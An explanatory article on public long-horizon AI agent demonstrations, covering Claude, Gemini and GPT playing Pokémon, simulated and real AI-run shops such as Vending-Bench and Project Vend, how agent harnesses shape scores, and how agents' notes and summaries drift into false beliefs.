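# Public long-horizon AI agent demonstrations: Claude Plays Pokémon and AI-run shops

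## What the demonstrations were and how an agent is kept running for weeks

In public long-horizon AI agent demonstrations, a language model works for days or weeks at one open-ended task while people watch. A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or OpenAI's GPT, is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. Starting in February 2025, developers had these models try to finish the 1990s video game Pokémon Red and run small shops at a profit. The runs became well known largely for the models' mistakes.

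In the spring of 2025, Claude was playing Pokémon Red live on the video site Twitch and was stuck in a cave called Mt. Moon. On its third attempt at the game, it got out by letting its whole team faint on purpose. The game sends a player whose Pokémon have all fainted back to a healing station, and the nearest one was outside the cave, so Claude escaped but still had to cross the cave. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* counted this among the more novel solutions of that attempt.

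A Pokémon run is a long-horizon task because it involves thousands of decisions that depend on one another. A wrong belief the model forms on Monday can still affect its play on Thursday. In an ordinary benchmark, which is usually a fixed list of questions with known answers, a mistake on one question does not affect the next. The run is also open-ended, because the organisers set a goal and let the model choose how to reach it, with no answer key for individual moves.

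Anyone could watch the Pokémon streams and read the reasoning the model wrote before each move. But few people outside Anthropic's offices saw its shop operating, and the public knows about it mainly from what Anthropic chose to publish.

### The rules of Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red is a role-playing game for the Game Boy, Nintendo's handheld console. Pokémon Blue, which the Gemini stream used, is nearly the same game. The player walks a character around a map, catches creatures called Pokémon and has them fight other Pokémon in turns. Eight towns have a gym, and beating its leader earns a badge. With all eight badges, the player can enter Victory Road, a cave where boulders must be pushed onto switches, which leads to the final opponents. Reports on the AI runs usually measure progress in badges.

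Mazes such as Viridian Forest and Mt. Moon lie between the gyms. Wild Pokémon attack at random in many of them, and the fights wear the team down. When the last team member faints, the player "blacks out" and wakes at the last Pokémon Center (a healing station) they visited, with less money but with badges and items intact. To pass other barriers, the player needs a particular item or conversation. A small tree blocks the road until one of the player's Pokémon has learned the move Cut. A locked door in an office tower opens with a key card found elsewhere in the building. The player must talk to a character called Bill before the story continues, and one of Claude's more promising runs ended because Claude never worked this out.

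Children managed all of this in the 1990s, but the game is hard for a machine because rewards come long after the actions that lead to them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that agents learning the game by trial and error may take tens of thousands of actions before they earn a badge, and that walking out of a town into a forest looks worthless at the time, although everything later depends on it. Claude and rival models have an advantage because they have already learned from a fair amount of writing about the game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model on the first public stream, could name the gym leaders in order, but it still had to work out how to reach them.

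### One step at a time

A language model on its own can only write text in response to text and, in recent models, images. It cannot press a button or order a crate of drinks, and it does nothing between responses. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Each turn of the loop is a step. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest version of an agent as a program that lets the model call tools repeatedly, based on its objective and what has happened so far.

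A tool call is model output in an agreed format. The developers tell the model beforehand which tools exist and what information each one needs. When the model writes a call, the surrounding program detects it, carries out the action and adds the result to what the model reads next. The harness is everything around the model: the loop, the instructions, the tools, the memory aids and any game or business data the program feeds in.

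The blogger michaelyliu6 reconstructed the early Claude harness from the broadcast. At each step, the program assembles a prompt containing descriptions of three tools, standing instructions, Claude's notes, a summary of earlier play and the most recent moves with their results. The latest result includes a screenshot and data that the program reads directly from the game's memory: the character's coordinates, badges and money, each Pokémon's health, and the squares the character can walk on. Claude replies with a paragraph of reasoning and an action. In a case that Engadget recorded, a Zubat, a small bat, attacked while the character was heading to square (24,24). Claude wrote that its strategy was to flee "to conserve resources", then pressed one button. The program passes the button press to an emulator (software that imitates the Game Boy), takes a new screenshot, adds it to the history,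 checks whether the history has grown too long, saves everything and starts the next step.

Escaping from one bat can take several of these steps, because the player has to move a cursor to the run option and then confirm it. Moving around the map takes less work, because Claude can name a square on the screen and a navigation tool works out the path and presses the buttons. Claude sees nothing between screenshots, so if the character walks into a tree, the only sign is that the next screenshot looks the same as the last.

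The shop agents use the same loop with different tools. Vending-Bench is a simulated vending-machine business in which the agent can read and send email, search the web and check its storeroom and bank balance. It also instructs a second agent, a stand-in for a human worker, which fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Late in one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 46 units of Red Bull left, about a week's supply at six or seven sales a day, and used the email tool to ask its supplier to change an order to 60 units at $1.95 each. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours. When a new day begins, another model (GPT-4o) writes the suppliers' replies. A few days after placing an order, the agent receives an email confirming that the goods are in the storeroom.

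In Anthropic's San Francisco office, real people replaced the simulated ones. The shopkeeper was a Claude-based agent named Claudius, and employees wrote to it through Slack. In one example from Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an employee asked whether the shop could stock Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, and Claudius searched the web and quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. To get a product into the fridge, Claudius also had to email a wholesaler, set a price on the checkout system, and send a request to staff at Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, who did the physical work for an hourly fee. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler, but nobody told Claudius.

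### Why the history does not fit

A model can consider only a limited amount of text and images at one step. Developers measure this limit, called the context window, in tokens, which are chunks of text about the length of a short word. The Claude model in the first stream had a window of 200,000 tokens. If each step adds 1,000 tokens for the screenshot, the game data and a paragraph of reasoning, the window is full after 200 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 35,000 actions to win three badges, which would fill the window about 175 times at that rate.

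A longer context window helps less than one might expect. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts more than a million tokens, but Google's developers noticed that their Pokémon agent tended to repeat old actions instead of forming new plans once its history grew well past 100,000 tokens. They describe this as anecdotal in their technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Backlund and Petersson compared GPT-4o mini agents with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of history, and those with more history did worse. This is consistent with Google's observation, but five runs per setting with a small model from 2024 is thin evidence about today's models. A longer history also costs more money, because the model rereads the whole prompt at every step. This is presumably why a Vending-Bench run uses about 25 million tokens even though the agent never sees more than 30,000 at once.

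So the developers discard most of the history and keep some of it in summaries and notes. On the Claude stream, once the history passed a set number of turns, the program had Claude write a detailed account of recent events, deleted the history and put the account at the start of a new one. The limit was 30 messages, according to Summify's machine-generated summary of an interview with the stream's developer. The Gemini stream summarised its history roughly every 100 actions.

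Notes are text that the model writes to a file or scratchpad so that the text survives the deletion. Claude's notes had sections for current status, progress, objectives and inventory, and Claude edited them with ordinary tool calls. One entry from Cerulean City listed three injured Pokémon by nickname with their remaining health, a balance of $1,839, the position of a bicycle shop, and a plan to heal the team and then look for the local gym. After each summary, another model read the notes and pointed out gaps and contradictions. Claudius also kept notes on its balances and expected cash flow so that this information would survive deletion.

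Vending-Bench doesn't use summaries. The program gives the agent the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and drops the rest. The agent can also write in a scratchpad and two small databases, but it isn't required to reread them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long report in its scratchpad every simulated day and never retrieved one, although Backlund and Petersson suspect that writing them may have helped its reasoning. Once the old history is gone, an agent can learn what it did last week only from its summaries and notes, and it can check them only against what it can observe now.

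### Who ran them, and why

The Pokémon streams had a human precedent in Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 stream whose viewers played Pokémon Red together by typing button names into the chat. Engadget reports 1.16 million participants, and according to Dexerto's *OpenAI is playing Pokemon Red live on Twitch* they beat the final boss after 16 days. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, was partly inspired by it when he began Claude Plays Pokémon as a side project in mid-2024. He tried again with each major model, and the project went public in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

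Hershey told Engadget that he wanted to learn how Claude copes with a job that keeps it busy "over a very long period of time". Finishing the game mattered less. He could have programmed a route for Claude, but that would have tested only whether Claude follows instructions, and he knew that it does. Anthropic also had a commercial interest. Hershey's job was to help customers build agents, and in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), published with the new model, the company presented the three badges as a sign of what such agents would be able to do.

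Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, started Gemini Plays Pokémon on 28 March 2025 to see how well Google's new model would play. On his project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), he asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark, since Claude and Gemini had different tools and received different information. OpenAI's models played on another Twitch channel, GPT_Plays_Pokemon. OpenAI's forum post *Livestream* promoted the o3 stream as a chance to watch the model plan, explain its reasoning and save to memory. GPT-5 followed later in 2025, as TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reported.

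The shops began with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company whose founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, wrote *Vending-Bench*. They wanted to know why nobody was employing models as digital co-workers when the models matched specialists on many short tests. They thought models might lack long-term coherence, the ability to stay sensibly on a task over a long time. Ordering drinks and setting prices are easy, so an agent that fails at them after three simulated months has probably not failed because the work was too difficult. They also wanted to measure whether a model can acquire capital, which many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require. They conceded that developers who tune their models to the score might strengthen that ability.

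Project Vend moved the exercise into a real office, where Anthropic let Claudius run a shop for about a month from a small refrigerator with some baskets on top. Anthropic reasoned that the economic value of models depends on how long they can work without human help. Its second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a later phase with newer models, shops in New York and London, and a Claude-based chief executive called Seymour Cash. Anthropic also lent the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to see how it fared among people it did not control. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in companies' offices. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it gave its aim as exposing safety problems in real deployments before they can do widespread harm.

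Andon Labs moved on to physical shops in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco for Andon Market and told an agent called Luna to open the shop for less than $100,000 and make a profit, according to SFist (2026). Luna hired two full-time workers, though Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) describes a café in Stockholm that opened the same month, run by an agent called Mona and staffed by human baristas.

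The table lists the main episodes. For Project Vend the dates are those of publication.

| Date | Episode | Model | Run by | Task | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude Plays Pokémon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, later successors | David Hershey, Anthropic | Finish Pokémon Red | Engadget |
| February 2025 | Vending-Bench | Nine models from three companies | Andon Labs | Run a simulated vending machine | Backlund and Petersson |
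| March 2025 | Gemini Plays Pokémon | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Joel Zhang | Finish Pokémon Blue | *Gemini 2.5* |
| 2025 | GPT Plays Pokémon | o3, then GPT-5 | The channel GPT_Plays_Pokemon | Finish Pokémon Red | TechRadar |
| June 2025 | Project Vend, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Run an office shop | Anthropic |
| December 2025 | Project Vend, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Run shops in three cities | Anthropic |
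| April 2026 | Andon Market, San Francisco | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Andon Labs | Run a shop with human staff | SFist |
| April 2026 | Andon Café, Stockholm | Gemini | Andon Labs | Run a café with human staff | Daily Sabah |

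## How much of the result belongs to the harness

Gemini finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, when no Claude model had finished the nearly identical Pokémon Red. This doesn't by itself show that Gemini was the better player, because Joel Zhang's program gave Gemini more information about the game and more tools than David Hershey's program gave Claude. Some of Gemini's lead came from the software around it, and people who follow the streams still argue about how much.

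### What each part makes up for

A Pokémon harness can describe the game in words, find routes, keep records and use a second model to criticise the first. Developers added each of these aids to make up for a weakness in the models of 2025.

Perception aids make up for a model's poor vision. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did very well on tests with real-world images but struggled to read the pixels of a Game Boy screen. Zhang's program therefore read facts from the game's memory and gave them to Gemini as text. It labelled each tile (one square of the map) with a type, such as ground, water, grass or a tree that the player can cut down, and it marked the exits to other maps. Gemini played about as well when Zhang removed the screenshots for part of the game, so it was mostly playing from the text. Because of the labels, Gemini also didn't need to notice that one small tree looked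 different from its neighbours, which a later Claude model failed to do for about four days.

Navigation aids make up for weak spatial reasoning. Without a map, an agent has to work out the layout of a cave from screenshots, most of which it has already discarded. Zhang's program kept a map for Gemini that recorded every tile the character had explored, with a count of visits, and left the rest blank. Gemini had standing instructions to explore, so the map filled in quickly. A high visit count also suggests that the agent is going in circles.

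For longer routes, Gemini could call a pathfinder. Claude's navigation tool was ordinary code, but Gemini's was another copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to work through a path-finding algorithm and check the result against the map. It found routes of up to 50 moves, and in extreme cases 150. Zhang later added a similar tool for the boulder puzzles in Victory Road. Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles without it and was making slow progress on the others.

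These two tools are hard to assign to either the harness or the model. Zhang decided to add them, but Gemini wrote most of both prompts and did the reasoning inside the tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model, could not find such long routes and often failed on simpler ones.

Memory aids make up for the discarded history. Besides the summaries that Gemini wrote every 100 turns, Zhang's program had it condense the old summaries every 1,000 turns. Gemini also kept a list of three main goals, with further entries such as contingency plans. The list matters because an errand in Pokémon can take a long time, and an agent that forgets the purpose of an errand may not finish it. To light up dark caves with the move Flash, Gemini had to catch ten kinds of Pokémon, go back to find the character who hands out the move, catch a Pokémon able to learn it, swap that Pokémon into the team and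 teach it the move.

The critic helps compensate for a model's difficulty noticing its own mistakes. Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini read the same material as the player and pointed out errors, including things the player had made up. A critic that reads false notes can also reinforce them.

A harness can also make the game harder. On the Cycling Road, a slope keeps pushing the character south. Zhang's program paused between button presses, so Gemini could not press quickly enough to leave a tile that was open only to the north, though a person with a Game Boy could have. Gemini tried various escapes for four hours and then used Fly, a move that carries the player to a town they have already visited. The trap doesn't exist in the ordinary game, so Gemini could not have read the solution in a walkthrough. Google's developers reasonably count this as good evidence of reasoning by the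 model.

### The three streams side by side

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compares the harnesses as of about mid-2025. The table combines that comparison with Google's description of the Gemini harness.

| Aid | Claude stream | GPT stream | Gemini stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Screenshot, location, squares the character can walk on, team's condition | Screenshot, location, team's condition, money, colours of the tiles | Screenshot, positions of objects, type of each tile, where the character can go |
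| Navigation | Tool that walks to a square on the screen | Button presses, and a minimap that the model builds itself | Map that fills in automatically, pathfinder, boulder-puzzle solver; later, tools that the model writes itself |
| Memory | Summaries and note files | Goal tracker and notepad | Summaries and goals; later, a notepad and markers on the map |

All three programs read some facts directly from the game's memory, so none of these models played from the screen alone. The Gemini stream gave its model the most help, because it labeled each tile with its purpose. The Claude program marked only where the model could walk, and Claude had to work out from the picture why a tile was blocked.

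Karten and colleagues also write that the main difference between the streams and their own system is that the streams gave the model no explicit way to evaluate its own decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the critic in Google's description, or with the second model that read Claude's notes on Hershey's stream. The streams kept changing, so any comparison of them holds only for a particular month.

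### Why the step counts cannot be ranked

The two reported times for Gemini 2.5 Pro to finish Blue, 813 hours and 406 hours, are both correct but come from different runs. The first run ended on 2 May 2025, after 813 hours and 106,505 steps. Zhang was building the harness during this run and changed it when Gemini had trouble, as he did with the boulder tool. The second run began on 22 May with the finished harness, which Zhang did not change, and took 406.5 hours.

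The finished harness may not be the only reason for the faster run. The second run also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and a new prompt, in which Zhang told the model to act like someone who had never played the game. But Gemini also had more to do in that run, because it went through the Seafoam Islands, a difficult dungeon that players can skip. Of the two figures, 406.5 hours is the better measure of what Gemini could do without a person repairing its tools during the run.

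OpenAI's models finished in far fewer steps:

| Run | Game | Steps | Hours | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | 106,505 | 813 | Harness changed during the run |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | – | 406.5 | Fixed harness, newer model version |
| GPT-5 | Red | 6,470 | – | GPT stream's harness |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | 9,454 | 108 | Fairly small harness, longer game |

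GPT-5's apparent 16-fold efficiency advantage over Gemini in these numbers may partly reflect the harness, which determines how much an agent can do in one step. To cross 30 squares of open ground, an agent limited to one button press per turn needs 30 steps. It needs only one if the harness accepts a list of 30 button presses, or a destination that a pathfinder can reach. Karten and colleagues found that the projects variously reported "steps", "actions" and "turns" without any shared definition.

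Hours are not a much better measure, because the streams freeze the game while the model thinks, so a slow model takes more hours but is not penalized in the game. Gemini's first run averaged about 27 seconds per step and GPT-5.1's about 41, which suggests that GPT-5.1 did more in each step, thought for longer, or both. Crystal is also a different and longer game than Red or Blue.

Step counts can still be useful for comparing runs in one unchanged harness, but the harness often changes even on a single stream. At one point, for example, Hershey let Claude press more buttons per step.

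Gemini's later runs are better evidence of how much the harness contributed. After viewers criticised the elaborate set-up, Zhang had Gemini play with less and less help. Around March 2026, it finished Blue without the minimap, the two specialised tools or the labels showing which tiles it could cross. This harness was roughly comparable to Claude's, although Gemini could still write Python programs to plan its routes. Claude finished Red about two months later, in May 2026, whereas Gemini had been a year ahead with the larger harness. The two-month lead is the fairer comparison of the models, but the harness may not account for all of the other ten months, because Gemini might have managed with the weaker one earlier if Zhang had tried it sooner.

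### Jev, and the question of who played

In September 2026, a model called Jev finished Pokémon Red in under 38 hours for about $1.65. Jev is a decision model, which chooses between options and gives odds for them. Ordinary code did most of what people would normally call playing. It read the game state, planned the routes and supplied a guide to what should happen next.

In *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, the project's developer, Christian Mathiesen, acknowledges that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". The page is also an advertisement, since Mathiesen works at Frigade, which sells an AI assistant that guides people through software. He had a commercial reason to stress the guide, but the guide also means that Jev's 38-hour run can't be treated as a faster version of Gemini's 406-hour run.

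Jev played the game if playing means choosing among the available moves. But much of the difficulty for Claude and Gemini was working out where they were, what to do next and how to get there, and Jev's code handled all of that.

Having a guide should not by itself disqualify Jev, since people who finish Pokémon with a printed walkthrough have still played the game. Large language models also have a sort of guide in what they have already learned about the game. Zhang told Gemini to act like a new player partly to remove this advantage. Google's developers think the instruction helped Gemini avoid some false beliefs taken from other Pokémon games, but may also have deprived it of useful knowledge in a few places. Jev differs in that a person put the right guide into the program, and the model never had to recall it or judge whether it was true.

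One could measure Jev's contribution by replacing it with random choices and seeing how far the same code gets. If the random version also finished, but more slowly, most of the credit would belong to the code. Google's developers did something similar when they ran several Gemini models in Zhang's harness, each with the same starting Pokémon. The choice of model strongly affected progress, so the result did not come from the large harness alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash took less time per action than 2.5 Pro but needed more actions.

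### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues ran the PokéAgent Challenge as a competition at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, from July to December 2025, and published the results in March 2026. They wanted to separate the model's effect from the harness's by giving every entrant the same game, information and clock.

The competition had one track for battles between agents and another for speedrunning, in which agents played Pokémon Emerald, a later game in the series, as quickly as possible from the start to the defeat of the first gym leader. The organisers divided the route into 15 milestones and scored agents by how many they reached and how long they took. An agent received the screen and some facts about its team, such as levels and health, but no information on items or the state of puzzles. Each set of button presses an agent sent to the game counted as one action,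 regardless of its length. The game kept running while the agent reasoned, so slow reasoning added to its time.

Models with no harness made practically no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations with characters.

The organisers then connected the game to Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These had tools for reading the game, pressing buttons and finding paths, but they still lost track of their progress. The organisers' own harness did better with the same frontier models, which is fairly direct evidence that the harness affects the result. It had a central agent that kept a plan of the route and called on specialised agents for battles, gym puzzles, checking objectives and reviewing its own play.

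The organisers also held the harness fixed and changed the model. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest of five frontier models, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone, but its runs took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes and cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models' runs. An average human player needed 1 hour 22 minutes, and the best human speedrunner needed 18 minutes.

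Of the 22 teams with valid entries in this track, six reached all 15 milestones. The winning team, Heatz, finished in 40 minutes 13 seconds with a division of labour similar to Jev's. A language model split the route into smaller goals and wrote a program for each. Heatz then trained neural networks to imitate those programs, improved the networks by trial and error, and used them to play the game. The networks found shortcuts that the programs lacked, such as avoiding unnecessary battles. The fastest entry in which a language model made the decisions during play took 1 hour 29 minutes, and its developer had divided the game into seven phases with a separate prompt for each.

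Another team, Deepest, finished fifth in 2 hours 4 minutes, but it used only 649 actions, against 1,608 for the winner, Heatz. Its agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and finished about 20 minutes faster than the average for the newer Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness. Comparing one entry with an average of several runs is rough, but it suggests that a harness can make up for a generation of model progress, at least early in the game. Deepest's additions included a guidebook with advice such as which starting Pokémon would do best against the first gym leader.

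Even when every model runs under the same conditions, the organisers' choices still affect the ranking. A running clock favours models that answer quickly, and Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro on time despite using more actions. The track also ends at the first gym, which takes a person an hour or two. The organisers chose this to keep costs down, but the challenge therefore barely tests how models handle the weeks of accumulated notes and mistakes that made the public streams interesting.

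### The same model with two scores

The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 measures the effect of a harness more cleanly than Pokémon does. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tests models with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, so it has to work out again any idea it left out. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next and compresses the conversation when it gets long.

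ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives one model's scores in both harnesses and the cost of each test. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
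| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |

The gap between the harnesses is larger than the gap between any two effort settings in the same harness. It shrinks as effort rises, so more thinking can apparently replace part of the lost memory. More thinking also made the tests cheaper, because the model solved the games in fewer actions, but even at maximum effort the Standard test cost about 50% more than the one with the adapter. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none.

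GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. ARC Prize lists it at 100%, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) links that score to the adapter. On the Standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. That is about 8 points above GPT-6 Astra's best Standard score, while changing the harness raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points.

The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the Standard harness, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's list of results, GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, which has 97.72%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the list can contain scores from either harness, which readers easily miss. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many people compared the 99.9% it scored with the adapter to the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6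 Sol, had scored on the Standard harness. TNW made the same comparison and later corrected it.

### Thin and thick harnesses

People who prefer a thin harness, with few aids, want to know what the model can do. Every aid a developer adds after watching the model fail contains some of the developer's understanding of the problem. If Gemini gets past a boulder puzzle soon after Zhang writes a boulder tool, the success is partly Zhang's. Hershey had a similar reason for not programming a route for Claude. Thin harnesses also leave more room for models to differ. On ARC-AGI-3, the best models of three companies are within about two points of each other in ARC Prize's list, so scores with the adapter now barely distinguish them.

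The argument for a thick harness is that nobody uses a model on its own. A business that puts an agent to work will give it records, search tools and whatever else helps, as Andon Labs later did with its shops, so a test that withholds these may underestimate what the agent would do in practice. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten Pokémon FireRed, did so badly on small puzzle games. OpenAI then ran the model with its earlier reasoning preserved and long conversations compressed, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but both settings are available to its customers, and neither contains any information about the puzzles.

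That last point is the best way to decide which aids should count as the model's own. Preserving a model's reasoning would help just as much in a shop or a programming job, and it reveals nothing about the task. A label saying that a tree can be cut down is useful only in Pokémon, and it contains information the player is supposed to work out. Jev's guide goes further, since it lays out what to do next for the whole game. The thin side is right to discount aids like these, but on ARC-AGI-3 I think OpenAI has the better argument, because the Standard harness discards work the model has already done.

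A pathfinder written by Zhang and one that Gemini writes during the run may do the same job, but only the second shows that the model can recognise its own weakness and build a tool to deal with it. Gemini's run in the weaker harness, where it had to write its own route-planning programs, is therefore a more impressive result than the faster 2025 run.

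## Lost state: when the agent's record of its situation is wrong

An agent has lost state when its beliefs about its situation are wrong. The same thing can happen to a person who returns to a game after a month away. On the Pokémon streams it could happen at any time, because the program repeatedly deleted the history and the model had to continue from its own summaries and notes.

### Forgotten, unseen and falsely believed

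The simplest cause is a forgotten fact. Suppose Claude finds a dead end in a Mt. Moon tunnel, and the program deletes that part of the history before anyone writes it down. The dead end is now missing from the agent's record. Claude may waste some steps walking down the tunnel again, but it will then rediscover the dead end.

An agent's record can lack a fact because the agent never noticed it. In Pokémon, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, circled a gym for days looking for a way in while the small tree it had to cut down was on its screen. It left to do something else and found the tree almost at once when it came back. Shop agents miss facts too. In its most profitable Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet based its orders on the stock left in the machine without counting the storeroom, so it bought goods it already had. An agent can go longer without a fact it never noticed than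 without one it forgot, but it has another chance to notice the fact each time it looks.

A false belief is a wrong claim that the agent has written into its notes, summary or list of goals and now trusts. This kind of error usually lasts longest because the program shows the agent the claim at every step, and the agent uses it to decide what to try. As a result, the agent seldom does anything that would disprove the claim, and it tends to interpret ambiguous events as fitting it.

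### How Claude cleared Mt. Moon without crossing it

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's escape from Mt. Moon by letting its team faint came from a false belief of this kind.

Before the third run, Claude received a better memory system, with short-term and long-term text files it could edit and archive. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a post written during the run, reports that the files improved its navigation. Then, after about 25 hours in the Mt. Moon cave, Claude lost a battle and blacked out. The game returned it to the last Pokémon Center it had visited, which was outside the entrance. Claude concluded that it had come out on the far side. It recorded Mt. Moon as cleared and deleted its notes on the routes through the cave, which it thought it no longer needed.

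The mistake was easy to make. Claude had learned in training that Route 4 leads to Cerulean, the next city, but the game uses the name Route 4 for the ground on both sides of the cave. Claude was on Route 4, but on the wrong side of the cave.

Claude then looked for a path to Cerulean that did not exist. Whenever it wandered back into Mt. Moon, it decided it had gone backwards and needed to get out. The quickest way out was to black out, so it let its team faint on purpose and woke up at the Pokémon Center. It believed the Center was beyond the cave, so each defeat looked like progress. Claude saved the method in a file as its blackout strategy for Mt. Moon. One viewer counted at least eight deliberate defeats in a row. On some of these visits, Claude was well on its way to the real exit when it gave up.

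The critic, a second model that read Claude's notes, should have caught such an error. But Claude had deleted the route notes and the remaining ones agreed with each other, so the critic had little evidence of a mistake. Its feedback was that Claude had certainly beaten Mt. Moon and should be able to go straight to Cerulean, which looked like independent confirmation of the mistake.

The critic also helped to end the episode. According to a viewer's comment under *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, it eventually recognised that Claude was stuck in a loop, and Claude went through the cave and reached Cerulean, almost three days after first entering the area. A critic that reads only the agent's record can notice repetition in it, but has much more trouble noticing that the agent is on the wrong side of a mountain.

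Claude's instructions may have made the false note harder to discard. According to another comment under the post, which cites an interview with Hershey, Claude's prior knowledge of Pokémon often did more harm than good, so the prompt told Claude to distrust its instincts and rely on the memories in its context. That is sensible when the notes are right, but an earlier run had shown the risk. By the end of that run, Claude's notes about its progress and how to continue were almost entirely false, and it kept exploring the southern wall of Cerulean City until the people running the stream gave up on it.

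### Context poisoning

Google's developers saw the same problem on the Gemini stream and named it "context poisoning". *Gemini 2.5* describes how false information about the game gets into several parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary, and can take a very long time to remove.

Their main example concerns a thirsty guard who blocks a road. In Pokémon Blue, the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to the guard. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard wants an item called Tea, which isn't in the original game. Gemini mixed up the two versions and spent many hours searching for the Tea or trying to hand it over.

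Claude's error at Mt. Moon began with a misread event, while Gemini's mistaken belief about the Tea came from its training. Both errors then persisted in much the same way. Gemini's goals and summaries repeated the belief from step to step, so it could outlast any particular piece of reasoning about the Tea. The belief was also hard to disprove by trying. Gemini could test whether a wall had a door by walking into it, but searching one town without finding the Tea didn't rule out the next town.

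Google's developers trace some of these fixations to Gemini's goal-setting and some to the stream's critic. They mention a plan to walk into a house and out again in the hope that a guard blocking the entrance would move. They also saw Gemini black out on purpose, as Claude had done, which cost it half its money.

The mechanism that preserved the Tea goal also preserved useful goals. In one run, Gemini lost to Misty, the second gym leader, and spent more than 24 hours training a Pikachu and a Bellsprout by about 25 levels in total before beating her. Its history was summarized far more often than that, so the plan must have survived many deletions. A summary can preserve a plan like this even if it is no better at telling true goals from false ones.

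Zhang's later instruction to play like a newcomer helps with errors like the one involving the Tea, but it would not have helped Claude at Mt. Moon, because a new player can also misunderstand a blackout.

### Vending-Bench as an experiment

Each Pokémon stream followed one run at a time, so it is hard to tell from the streams how often agents lose state. Backlund and Petersson ran their simulated vending machine business many times under the same conditions. Their February 2025 results are out of date, since the models are old and Andon Labs has released a second version of the benchmark, but the paper is still one of the clearest accounts of how these failures start.

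Each agent began with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. A run lasted 2,000 messages, or ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. Backlund and Petersson ran every model five times and scored it by net worth, which is its cash, the money still in the machine, and its unsold goods at wholesale price. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task did the agent's job for five hours through a chat interface.

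GPT-4o estimated a normal price, normal daily sales and sensitivity to price for each product. The simulation then calculated each day's sales from the agent's prices, the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of goods, plus random noise. It had no tricks, and a machine with reasonably priced drinks should make money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet discovered that it sold more at weekends, which the human player did not.

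| Player | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Day sales stopped (mean) | Day memory filled (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 86 | 52 |
| Human, one run | $844.05 | $844.05 | 67, the end of the run | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 15 | 9 |
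| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 8 | 32 |
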